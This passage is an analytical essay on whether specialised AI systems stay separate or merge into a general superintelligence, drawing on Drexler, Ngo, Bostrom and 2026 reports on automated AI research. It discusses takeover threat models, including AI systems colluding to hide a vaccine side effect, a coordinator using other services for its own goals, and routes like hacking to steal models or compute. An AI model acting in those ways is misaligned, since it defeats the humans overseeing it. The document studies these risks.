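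The distinction between the two models is also unclear, because services that can build almost any AI system can presumably build a general agent too. Drexler thought someone probably would build one unless others actively prevented it.

He wrote before language models became widely useful, and imagined separate systems for separate services. After GPT-4, he acknowledged that a single general technology could translate, summarise, converse and write code. This weakened his argument that building so many functions into one agent would be harder than building them separately, though he did not think it refuted the argument. He still thought CAIS described the industry fairly well, because companies use extra training and instructions to fit general models to particular roles.

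Genewein and colleagues call the specialisation in today's groups of AI agents often superficial, because the members are commonly general models with different instructions. Such groups often gain more from working in parallel than from dividing the work by skill. They are poor evidence that specialists can coexist, since each member has the general abilities of its underlying model, even if its role is narrow.

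### Does the coordinator have to be general?

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing giant general models with "societies" of small, genuinely narrow specialists, partly to save energy. They estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters can answer a short query on a laptop using about 3 joules. Two of them also worked on the medical specialist QwQ-Med-3.

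Suppose a doctor asks such a society how to treat a diabetic patient with kidney disease. A coordinating model, the orchestrator, identifies what the doctor needs and requests any missing details. It then divides the question among specialists in diabetes, kidney disease, heart disease, drugs and clinical guidelines. Some can start at once, but the drug specialist has to wait for the kidney assessment, because kidney function affects which drugs are safe. The specialists can also query one another. A final stage compares their answers, resolves conflicts and checks the result against guidelines, or refers the case to a human expert if too much remains uncertain.

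Belova and colleagues describe the orchestrator in one place as general-purpose and in another as a model trained on a whole field, such as medicine. Neither version needs all of the specialists' knowledge. That seems reasonable if the orchestrator only sends questions to the right specialist, since a family doctor can refer a patient to a heart surgeon without being able to operate. But the orchestrator must also identify how the parts of a request depend on each other, and something has to decide which of two conflicting answers to trust. A proof checker can often do that in mathematics, but no comparable program can settle a disagreement between a trade specialist and a defence specialist over the terms of a treaty.

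The coordinator of a network that covers everything therefore needs broad competence, although it needn't be superhuman in every domain. If it isn't competent enough, better specialists will hardly help. Suppose a request has five parts and each specialist gets its part right 99 per cent of the time, but the coordinator divides the request correctly only 80 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the network succeeds about 76 per cent of the time.

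| System | Request divided correctly | Each part done correctly | Whole request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80% | 99% | 76% |
| Better specialists | 80% | 99.9% | 80% |
| Better coordinator | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| One general system | No division needed | 97% | 86% |

In this invented example, the general system beats the original network, even though each specialist outperforms the general system in that specialist's own field. The network wins when it has a better coordinator.

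There is some evidence that good coordination helps. Belova and colleagues cite MasRouter, a system that sends queries to models of a suitable size, which improved performance by 1.8 to 8.2 per cent and used less computation. These gains are useful but modest, and they don't show that a group of small models could match the best general model across every field.

Belova and colleagues expect the society to approach the breadth of AGI as it gains members, which they think would make a single general model redundant. The society's owner could add a specialist in a rare disease without retraining the others, because only the orchestrator would have to learn when to consult it. If one company ran the whole society, it would be building a general system from parts. But Belova and colleagues also suggest that hospitals, universities and companies could each build and maintain their own specialists,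 in which case no single owner would control them all.

### When a group acts as one agent

Genewein and colleagues list cooperation among many AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. Each of these agents has roughly the general ability of an ordinary person, so they are not specialists. Drawing on the philosophers List and Pettit, Genewein and colleagues suggest that such agents could form a "group agent", for example a fully automated corporation, with beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members.

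A group's vote can produce a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose three systems assess a vaccine and approve it if a majority considers it safe and a majority considers it effective. The first system judges it both safe and effective, the second safe but ineffective, and the third effective but unsafe. Two consider it safe and two consider it effective, so the group approves it, even though the second and third systems would each have rejected it on their own.

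A network of specialists could have a central authority or none. Human managers can talk to only a few people at a time, so large organisations need many layers of management. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive might communicate directly with every worker, making central control of a huge group more practical. Alternatively, prices and auctions could coordinate the agents with nobody in charge. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Tomašev and colleagues on these virtual agent economies, in which many local decisions might add up to abilities that no participant has alone.

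Genewein and colleagues add that if specialising makes AI more efficient, specialists will have to coordinate, and group agency may easily follow. Narrower specialists need each other more, which makes it harder for them to stay independent. But needing each other is not enough to make them one agent. A carmaker and its tyre supplier can depend on each other for decades and remain separate firms, with separate accounts and occasional legal disputes.

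### Four tests for one system or many

Genewein and colleagues deliberately define superintelligence without drawing a precise line between an individual and a collective, but deciding whether specialists coexist requires one. Useful tests are whether the members have common goals, whether anyone controls them all, whether they share what they learn, and whether they can refuse each other's requests.

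The members of a network have common goals if they all work towards the same result, even when some of them lose money or influence by doing so. Members with separate goals cooperate only while each expects to benefit. Drexler noted that there is no standard way to combine several agents' goals into one. Rational agents can even settle on an outcome when another would be better for some of them and worse for none.

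Common control means that one person or organisation can give orders to every member of the network, move computing power between members and switch any of them off. The members don't need to share goals. For instance, a company might manage two services with opposing goals, one trained to propose designs and the other to find fault with them.

The network's members will probably converge in ability if they are copies of one model and pool all their experience. They are more likely to stay specialised if they learn separately, especially if their owners keep valuable lessons secret.

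Finally, members can refuse one another if each can turn down a request and keep operating. The client's options also matter. Drexler objected to treating competing services as a single entity because a client who is unhappy with one can go to its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent.

Whether a network of specialists amounts to one general superintelligence depends mostly on who controls the members and whether they can refuse. An owner that can overrule every member can also change their goals and make them share what they learn. Members with identical goals, however, might still refuse one another's requests if they disagreed about the facts. Common goals also matter, because shared values alone can produce a singleton in Bostrom's looser sense.

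### One vaccine, two networks

Suppose a health ministry orders 100 million doses of a vaccine against a new virus. Someone must choose which part of the virus the vaccine will present to the immune system, decide how to deliver it, predict side effects, design the trials, plan manufacturing and prepare the application for approval. Six specialised AIs could do this work, each far better than human experts at its own task and unable to do the others.

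In the first network, one company owns all six specialists and the coordinator that divides their work. When the side-effects specialist reports a problem, the coordinator sends the results straight to the design specialist and gives it more computing power. Every failed design goes into a shared store for later projects. The side-effects specialist can object to the revised vaccine, but the company can overrule it or replace it with a less cautious model.

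In the second network, six rival firms each own one specialist, and the ministry signs a contract with every firm. The design firm tells the others only what their contracts require, because knowing about its failed designs would help a competitor. The manufacturer can decline the work or demand more money, and the ministry can then approach another manufacturer. If the side-effects firm refuses to support the vaccine, the other five can't force it to, though the ministry might look for a second opinion.

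| Test | One owner | Rival firms |
|---|---|---|
| Common goals | Yes, the company sets a target for the whole project | No, each firm seeks its own profit |
| Common control | Yes, the company can redirect or replace any specialist | No, each firm controls only its own |
| Shared learning | Yes, through the common store | Little beyond what the contracts require |
| Freedom to refuse | No, the company can overrule any objection | Yes, within the terms of a contract |

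The first network counts as one system on all four tests. If it could handle every other kind of request as well as it handles vaccines, it would be a general superintelligence, and the world would be in the *one general system* case. The second network counts as several systems. Even if firms like these together covered every domain, the world would still be in the *specialists only* case, because no system would cover everything and none would control the rest. The human economy already works like this, since it makes vaccines that no individual could make alone. Drexler called it a "diffuse intelligent system" and argued that general tendencies do not give such a system a will of its own.

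Real arrangements could fall between the two. If all six firms licensed the same general model, there would be several general systems with separate owners. If the ministry hired one contractor to manage the whole project, that contractor might gain enough influence to direct the other firms in practice. Merging all six firms would turn the second network into the first.

The firms might also collude, for instance by hiding a side effect that would cost them all money. Drexler listed conditions that make collusion among AI systems easier, including small numbers, similar histories and aims, and repeated dealings in which everyone can see what the others do. Six firms that work together on every vaccine would be few and would know each other well. Their different aims would make collusion harder, and so would independent critics, since any one critic could expose the problem. Drexler concluded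 that collusion is easy to avoid among AI systems that answer questions and that developers can isolate from one another. Firms that negotiate contracts can't be isolated to the same degree, so his conclusion may be too optimistic for them.

One owner can usually work faster than six. If the design needs four revisions, the design and side-effects specialists might have to exchange data each time. A company that owned both might do this in an hour, whereas two separate firms might need a week to agree on price and confidentiality. If trials and manufacturing take 40 weeks in either case, the company finishes in about 40 weeks and the firms in about 44. For a piece of software that required one day of other work, the company would finish in just over a day and the firms in 29 days. AI negotiators could shorten the delays considerably, but the firms would still have reasons to keep secrets.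 A single owner's advantage is therefore likely to be largest in fast, purely digital work and smaller where everyone has to wait for physical experiments.

### Would an integrated agent do better?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single system could do everything. He doubted the services would stay ahead permanently. In his view, powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

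One of Ngo's reasons was that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. Drexler had argued that specialised knowledge usually comes in loosely connected blocks, so merging the daily work of organic chemists and financial managers would bring little benefit. Each is probably right about some tasks. Vaccine production divides fairly well because each stage produces something definite to pass on, such as a molecule or a trial plan. Treaty negotiation is much harder to divide, because a concession on fishing may change what each side will accept on defence.

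Ngo also pointed out that people use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If AI services also need similar abilities, it may be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a single system that can also learn new tasks quickly. Drexler's model allows services to share components, which would avoid some of the duplication. But the success of general language models since 2019 supports Ngo's argument, for instance in programming contests.

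Coordinating the specialists raises a separate problem. Ngo argued that a service able to combine others for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to carry out long, complex plans. Such a service would be hard to keep bounded, and if it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Drexler treated coordination as one more service, and expected competing proposals and independent critics to keep any one service in check. Ngo anticipated that Drexler would also divide the coordinator into bounded parts, and thought the real disagreement was whether such a coordinator could compete with an undivided one.

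People might remove some of the checks themselves. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. Ngo expected companies to merge their narrow systems into one that makes decisions by itself, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

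Ngo also predicted that unified agents, once built, would overtake systems of services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and try harder to improve themselves. Drexler answered that services can do anything an agent can do, including AI research, and that putting all these functions inside one agent hides their complexity without reducing it. This is a good reply to the claim that services must lack some ability, but a weaker one to Ngo's point about efficiency. Two systems with the same abilities may still differ enough in speed or cost for one to drive the other out of the market.

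Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services. A system that learns by practising in simulated worlds, somewhat as evolution shaped people, might acquire its own drives. He also noted that people choose what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to seek, and that AI systems able to make such choices might eventually outperform those that can't. If so, developers would be under pressure to build agents. Drexler thought the practical incentives to build agents were weak, because customers and armies want particular results and don't need a self-directed agent to get them.

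Some tasks may need general ability even if they don't need an agent. Alexander gives the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack, for which there are few past cases to learn from. People facing such a problem rely on common sense, which they have probably built up from experience in thousands of domains. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that AI will need this kind of reasoning, but regards it as another service that needn't be an agent. However, a service with superhuman reasoning in virtually every domain would be general even if it was not an agent, so Drexler's view does not support the claim that specialists can coexist without one becoming general.

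## Would a superintelligent specialist make itself general?

Specialists with rival owners could coexist for years and then stop being specialists. The main reason to expect this is that some domains are far more useful than others for acquiring new abilities. A system that is superhuman at drug design can produce better drugs, but one that is superhuman at AI research can produce better AI systems, including ones that design drugs, draft contracts and plan factories.

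For this argument to work, AI systems must become superhuman at AI research before they are general. Someone must then want to use that skill to gain breadth, and the research must produce ability in other domains, not just cheaper training. The system also needs enough data, chips and time to enter those domains. If all this happens even once, the *specialists only* case no longer holds, however narrow the other systems remain. The same is true if the research specialist builds a general successor instead of becoming general itself.

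### Indirect reach and the six superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished a system's direct reach, which is what it can do with its current abilities, from its indirect reach, which also includes what it could do after building the tools or successors it lacks. He argued that faster minds, more numerous minds and better minds all have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. People may have the same indirect reach too, because they may eventually create a superintelligence.

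Indirect reach means little without a time limit, since people have had brains like ours for tens of thousands of years and have not yet built a superintelligence. Bostrom expected any form of superintelligence to create the other forms much faster than people could create the first one. How much faster would depend on its skills, and he listed six "cognitive superpowers" that matter most.

| Superpower | What the system excels at | How it could help a specialist gain other abilities |
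|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Designing and improving AI | It builds a better version of itself |
| Strategising | Long-range planning | It gets human researchers to improve it |
| Social manipulation | Persuading people | It talks people into supplying money or data |
| Hacking | Finding flaws in computer systems | It steals models or computing power |
| Technology research | Inventing and engineering | It designs better chips or instruments |
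| Economic productivity | Work that earns money | It pays for the training it needs |

Intelligence amplification is the most direct route to generality, because a system could use it to acquire the other five. A drug-design specialist has at most technology research. It might earn enough to pay for someone else's AI research, but that would be a slow way to become general.

Bostrom was unsure whether a system could have some of these superpowers for long without gaining the rest. Building a machine with any one of them seemed to him an AI-complete problem, although he could imagine an engineering AI that was superb at technology and incompetent at everything else. If superhuman AI research is AI-complete, there may never be a research specialist, because the first system able to do it would already be close to general. That would be a stronger reason to doubt that specialisation could last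 than the argument about indirect reach.

### Who would want a general system?

A system that could build the abilities it lacks might never try. Bostrom reasoned that almost any agent with long-term goals has a reason to become more intelligent, because intelligence helps with nearly every goal. A program that answers a question about network design and then stops has no such reason. Bostrom acknowledged that even an agent with long-term goals might not seek more intelligence if it could get reliable expert advice elsewhere. It might also decide against creating a successor that might not share its goals.

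A specialised system's owners are more likely than the system itself to want it to become general. A company whose system led the world in AI research could sell that research, but could also use it to enter every other market. Drexler's view is that automated research need not be done by a single agent, but the company would still have this motive, because it could direct a collection of services to enter those markets.

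AI companies already describe part of this plan. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic told investors it uses each version of Claude to help build the next, and expects the computing power it spends this way to keep accelerating its progress. OpenAI, however, denied in *Research acceleration* that its reporting implied an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. Both companies sell general-purpose models, so their plans are only indirect evidence of what the owner of a specialist system would do.

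### How much AI research do AI systems do today?

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI devised and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did not reach AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

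Claude also produced the ratings. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that one Claude agent read internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 activities, another system investigated how the work was done, and a third rated AI's contribution. Anthropic acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 could also exaggerate the change. If much of the work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of it into AL4 by August.

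OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

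Original ideas still come mostly from people. Infobae reports that the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One said their main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named. If a research specialist is emerging, it is so far much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to study.

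Results on real work also look less dramatic than results on benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast but becoming harder to measure. Both views could be right if AI is improving quickly at the easily measured parts of research and more slowly at the rest.

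The best outside estimate comes from METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, it concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports a range of 1.3 to 3 times for this figure, and says that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. On a simple reading, AI help accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without it the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

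Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that 80 per cent. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate still deserves more weight than a company's own index, because METR saw the internal data and had no product to sell.

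### Can the feedback sustain itself?

AI can speed up AI research without starting a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of researchers, the computing power for training and all other outside inputs stopped growing. Their condition for it multiplies three quantities:

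return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1.

Better algorithms here are ones that need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year. For the last quantity they used 6.5, meaning that tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 7 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

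Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the actual figure was about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, and by the same arithmetic, reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

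If each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, the feedback fades. Suppose researchers triple the efficiency of their algorithms, which adds 7 points. Those points multiply research effort by about 1.85, and efficiency improves by the same factor. The next round multiplies efficiency by about 1.4, and the one after that by 1.2. If each point raised research effort by 15 per cent, the original tripling would lead to almost another tripling, and the process could continue.

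Feedback that fades can still make progress much faster while outside inputs keep growing. With these figures, each gain leads to another about 0.56 times as large on a logarithmic scale, and so on. Including the original gain, the total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the original. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

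But their 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the current figure is probably higher. They expected it to keep rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The threshold is about whether it compounds, and nobody has measured the feedback well enough to be confident. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the existing evidence is insufficient to forecast the automation of AI research.

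### Better research does not improve every domain equally

Self-sustaining acceleration in AI research could produce an excellent AI researcher that is still mediocre at medicine. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. The broad ones may lag if they depend on something better algorithms can't supply, such as data from clinical trials.

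They expect the fastest gains in fields where a computer can quickly check the work, including software, games and mathematics. Faster AI progress could therefore solve old problems in mathematics while barely changing fields where work is harder to check. The result might be a very strong specialist in AI research and related subjects, with other specialists still ahead in medicine or diplomacy. This is the best economic argument for lasting coexistence even if AI research is automated.

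The case for lasting specialisation depends on progress in one domain not spilling over into others, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that it might. They give the example of a research system that discovers how to learn from far fewer cases. If that cut the number of cases a medical system needs from 10,000 to 500, a rare disease with 250 new patients a year would take two years to learn instead of 40. One such discovery could shorten the time needed to enter dozens of domains at once.

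AI research may also stall because AI helps with only some parts of it. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress is rapid at first and then stops until AI learns to improve the other process too.

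People are currently one of these bottlenecks. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, so an infinitely fast agent would cut only two hours from a ten-hour session. Earlier in the year, human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Running many agents at once makes up for some of the waiting, and agents that need less supervision would remove more of it. This bottleneck therefore looks temporary, unless companies decide to keep people in charge for safety.

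A system also can't improve at something if nobody can tell whether it has improved. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. It is mild in programming, where tests can usually catch a bad answer, and severe in fields where the system is more capable than the people judging it. If a system proposed a peace treaty that no diplomat fully understood, people might need ten years to find out whether the treaty was any good. Without a reliable score, automated research might stall or make the system worse.

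### Barriers to entering a domain

Even a superhuman researcher has to wait for experiments that it can't simulate. Genewein and colleagues point to experiments on living organisms, and to limits such as the speed of chemical reactions and the time it takes to move heavy objects. A more intelligent system could choose better experiments and run fewer of them, but it couldn't make each one much faster.

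Private records can replace some of those experiments. A specialist that can't buy a drug company's records must repeat the work or find a method that needs less data.

Computing power is a barrier even in purely digital fields, because an automated researcher still needs chips to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. Finding new ideas also tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues mention an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They think AI could meet that kind of demand quite easily, because at current growth rates the same budget would run 18 times as many artificial researchers after a little more than a year.

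More chips require factories, power stations and planning permission, which all take longer than changing software. Cunningham and colleagues note that opposition from local residents contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Training also takes time, as Beren points out. If training a successor takes three to six months, a developer with a one-year lead has time for only two to four generations before its rivals reach its starting point. The software around a model can improve much faster, because changing it doesn't require retraining the model.

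Some domains also need physical equipment. A system that designs factories can work from a data centre, but one that runs them needs sensors, machines and people to do repairs. A wealthy specialist could pay for all of these, so the need for them is more of a delay than a barrier.

These barriers protect some specialists from an AI-research specialist much more than they protect others. Software companies, tax advisers and chip designers work with digital material that a newcomer could learn quickly. A drug developer with secret records, its own laboratories and experience of running trials is better protected. An AI-research specialist would probably spread through the digital domains first, and might become superhuman in most of them long before it could replace a hospital.

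### Buying instead of building

A specialist that needs a skill can often buy the result from someone who already has it. Suppose an AI-research company needs chip designs, and a chip specialist charges £2 million a year for them. Developing the skill would cost the company £30 million, and using it would cost £500,000 a year. Doing the work itself would save the company £1.5 million a year, so it would need 20 years to recover the £30 million, and it would probably buy the designs instead. A specialist that buys a service doesn't gain the ability to perform it, so it remains a specialist under the coverage criterion.

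Automated AI research makes building cheaper. If it cut the cost to £3 million, the investment would pay for itself in two years. The chip specialist could respond by lowering its price, but it couldn't sell below cost for long.

The economic principle of comparative advantage gives another reason to expect specialists to keep trading. Suppose a company earns £10 for each hour a particular chip spends on AI research and £3 for each hour it spends on protein design. Even if the company would be the world's best protein designer, each hour spent on proteins would earn it £7 less than AI research, so it would do better to leave proteins to someone else. A surgeon who types quickly still employs a secretary for the same reason.

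The principle applies only while chips are scarce. If the company could rent another chip for £1 an hour, it could use it for proteins and earn £2 profit without giving up any AI research. A surgeon, by contrast, can't add hours to the day. Comparative advantage therefore protects specialists much less if chips become plentiful than if demand for computing power keeps its price high.

Genewein and colleagues describe how trade could deepen specialisation. When each member of a group does what it does best, the group saves resources that it can use to grow and to support still narrower roles. They observe that Einstein could not have produced general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. Among AI systems, the same process could create new specialists faster than a general system absorbed the old ones. But Genewein and colleagues leave open whether division of labour will matter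 much for AI.

Companies also develop skills in-house when they don't trust the supplier, even if buying would be cheaper. A supplier can raise its price, refuse an order or learn its customer's secrets. Few specialists would want a rival to run their cyber-defence, even at a lower price. A specialist is therefore most likely to add the skills that matter most for its independence.

### How long would catching up take?

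Entering a domain is easier than leading it, because the incumbent keeps improving. Suppose a drug-design specialist is eight times as productive as a newcomer and doubles its productivity every 12 months. The newcomer catches up only if its own productivity doubles faster.

| Months from the start | Incumbent, doubling every 12 months | Newcomer, doubling every 12 months | Newcomer, doubling every 6 months |
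|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 24 | 32 | 4 | 16 |
| 36 | 64 | 8 | 64 |

The faster newcomer draws level after 36 months. The slower one never does, because the incumbent stays eight times ahead. The general formula is

months to catch up = log₂(lead) / (1/newcomer's doubling time − 1/incumbent's doubling time).

An eightfold lead is three doublings, so a newcomer that doubles every 6 months needs 3 / (1/6 − 1/12), or 36 months, to catch a leader that doubles every 12. It would need 12 months if it doubled every 3 months, and 108 months, or nine years, if it doubled every 9. A newcomer that is only slightly faster therefore takes a long time to close a large lead.

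A two-year delay at the start makes the newcomer catch up four years later. If it has to spend 24 months on trials before it can begin to improve, the incumbent's lead grows from 8 to 32 in the meantime. The newcomer then needs another 60 months to catch up, for a total of 84.

AI research could let the newcomer improve faster than the incumbent. A developer that doubled its pace of progress, as METR estimates Anthropic has, would cut a doubling time of 12 months to 6. But the incumbent can also use AI to speed up its own research, perhaps AI bought from the company that is trying to catch up. Beren notes that if everyone improves at the same rate, the gap between them stays constant instead of compounding. The research specialist stays faster only if it keeps its best methods to itself.

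But a newcomer can become general without catching up. Suppose that a score of 4 in this domain is far beyond any human expert. The faster newcomer reaches that score after 12 months, when the incumbent is still four times ahead. If it has done the same in every other domain, it is a general superintelligence that trails a specialist in each of them. The slower newcomer reaches 4 after 24 months, even though it never gains on the incumbent.

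A limit on performance would also help newcomers. If no system could score above 16, the incumbent would reach the limit after 12 months and the slower newcomer after 48. A lead in reading medical scans might disappear this way, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. In AI research or cyber-defence, the limit may be so far off that it makes no practical difference.

### Keeping AI specialised on purpose

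People might keep AI systems specialised even if technology doesn't. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, proposed this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argued that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that people can get most of the benefits of AI from systems that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable at one task and does nothing unless somebody runs it. Aguirre called for legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and for strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties.

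Microsoft AI put forward a commercial version of the idea in November 2025. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, used the phrase "humanist superintelligence" for very advanced AI that serves people, works within limits and tends to focus on particular domains, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. He also wanted everyone to have an AI companion to help them learn and work, but such a companion would probably have to be fairly general to do this well.

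Developers can also leave a domain out of a system's training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with about 7 billion parameters. The models did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data, and they resisted learning the subject when trained further on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the missing kind of text. However, they could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

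Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, tested the method on a whole domain by removing medical material. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. This handicap may not last, because Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 7,000-fold increase would take a little under four years. But the handicap grew with the size of the model, so filtering might hold back larger models for longer.

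Filtering training data is least useful against the specialist that matters most here, one in AI research. Even if it knew no medicine, it could collect medical texts and train a successor on them, provided it had the chips and nobody stopped it. Limiting computing power would work better than limiting knowledge, because every route to a successor requires training, which takes computing power. A developer could also filter out AI research itself, but would then give up one of the most valuable things a system can do.

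The usual objection to all these proposals is that competition rewards whoever abandons them. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both keep their systems specialised, and 8 if both build general ones. If only one builds a general system, it earns 12 and the other earns 7. Each company earns more by building a general system whatever the other does, so both build one and earn 8. Genewein and colleagues accept that accidents or a public backlash might lead to a deliberate slowdown, but warn that economic pressure and international rivalry could override it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has similarly argued that a pause in AI development by one laboratory would only change who leads, and has called for a verifiable mechanism that could slow development worldwide.

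Governments can change these payoffs. If liability or a tax reduced the payoff from owning a general system by 3, a company that built one alone would earn 9 instead of 12, and two companies that both built one would earn 5 each instead of 8. Each company would then do better by keeping to the limit, whatever the other did. Aguirre's liability rules are meant to do roughly this. They work only if both companies are subject to them, which is a serious weakness when one is American and the other Chinese.

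Aguirre's reply to that weakness is that very few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, so governments could track them and enforce a limit on computing power across borders. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, the same limit allows the equivalent of 27 times as much training after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would restrict more ordinary uses of computers and meet more resistance.

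Limits are also easier to keep where customers don't want generality. A hospital that buys a system for reading scans gains little if the system can also negotiate treaties, and it may prefer a narrower product that a regulator can test thoroughly. But the hospital's preference doesn't stop the companies that train the underlying models from building a general system and selling the hospital a restricted version. A limit therefore has to cover the systems developers build, as well as the products they sell, to prevent a general superintelligence.

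## Could one system dominate the others, and does specialisation prevent it?

Even if every system stays specialised, one could take control of the rest. Specialisation protects the others if an attacker needs much longer to learn the skills it lacks than its targets need to learn the ones they lack, but otherwise it can leave them more exposed. The outcome also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much it needs its rivals and whether they can combine against it.

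### Dominance without generality

Bostrom calls a lead of this kind a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to take complete control of the world. An agent can have such an advantage and not use it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, though its arsenal may have been too small to do so.

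The definition does not require breadth. The economist Noah Smith argued in *Superintelligence is already here, today* (Noahpinion, March 2026) that AI could take control of the planet without surpassing people at every mental task. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and the rabbit in Smith's example can tell sounds apart much more finely, but people still control the planet. He guessed that current AI could defeat humanity if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated chain of production for AI. He accepted that he might be wrong, but doubted that he would still be wrong in three or four years.

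The comparison with animals is weaker when the rivals are other superintelligences. People had an enormous lead in language, planning and toolmaking over chimpanzees, which had no comparable strength to defend themselves with. A specialised superintelligence would be far ahead of people in at least one field, and that lead might well help it defend itself. Smith's condition about production is also hard to meet, because making AI without people involves designing chips, running factories, generating power and mining raw materials. A system that could do all this would be broad, even if it was poor at medicine and law.

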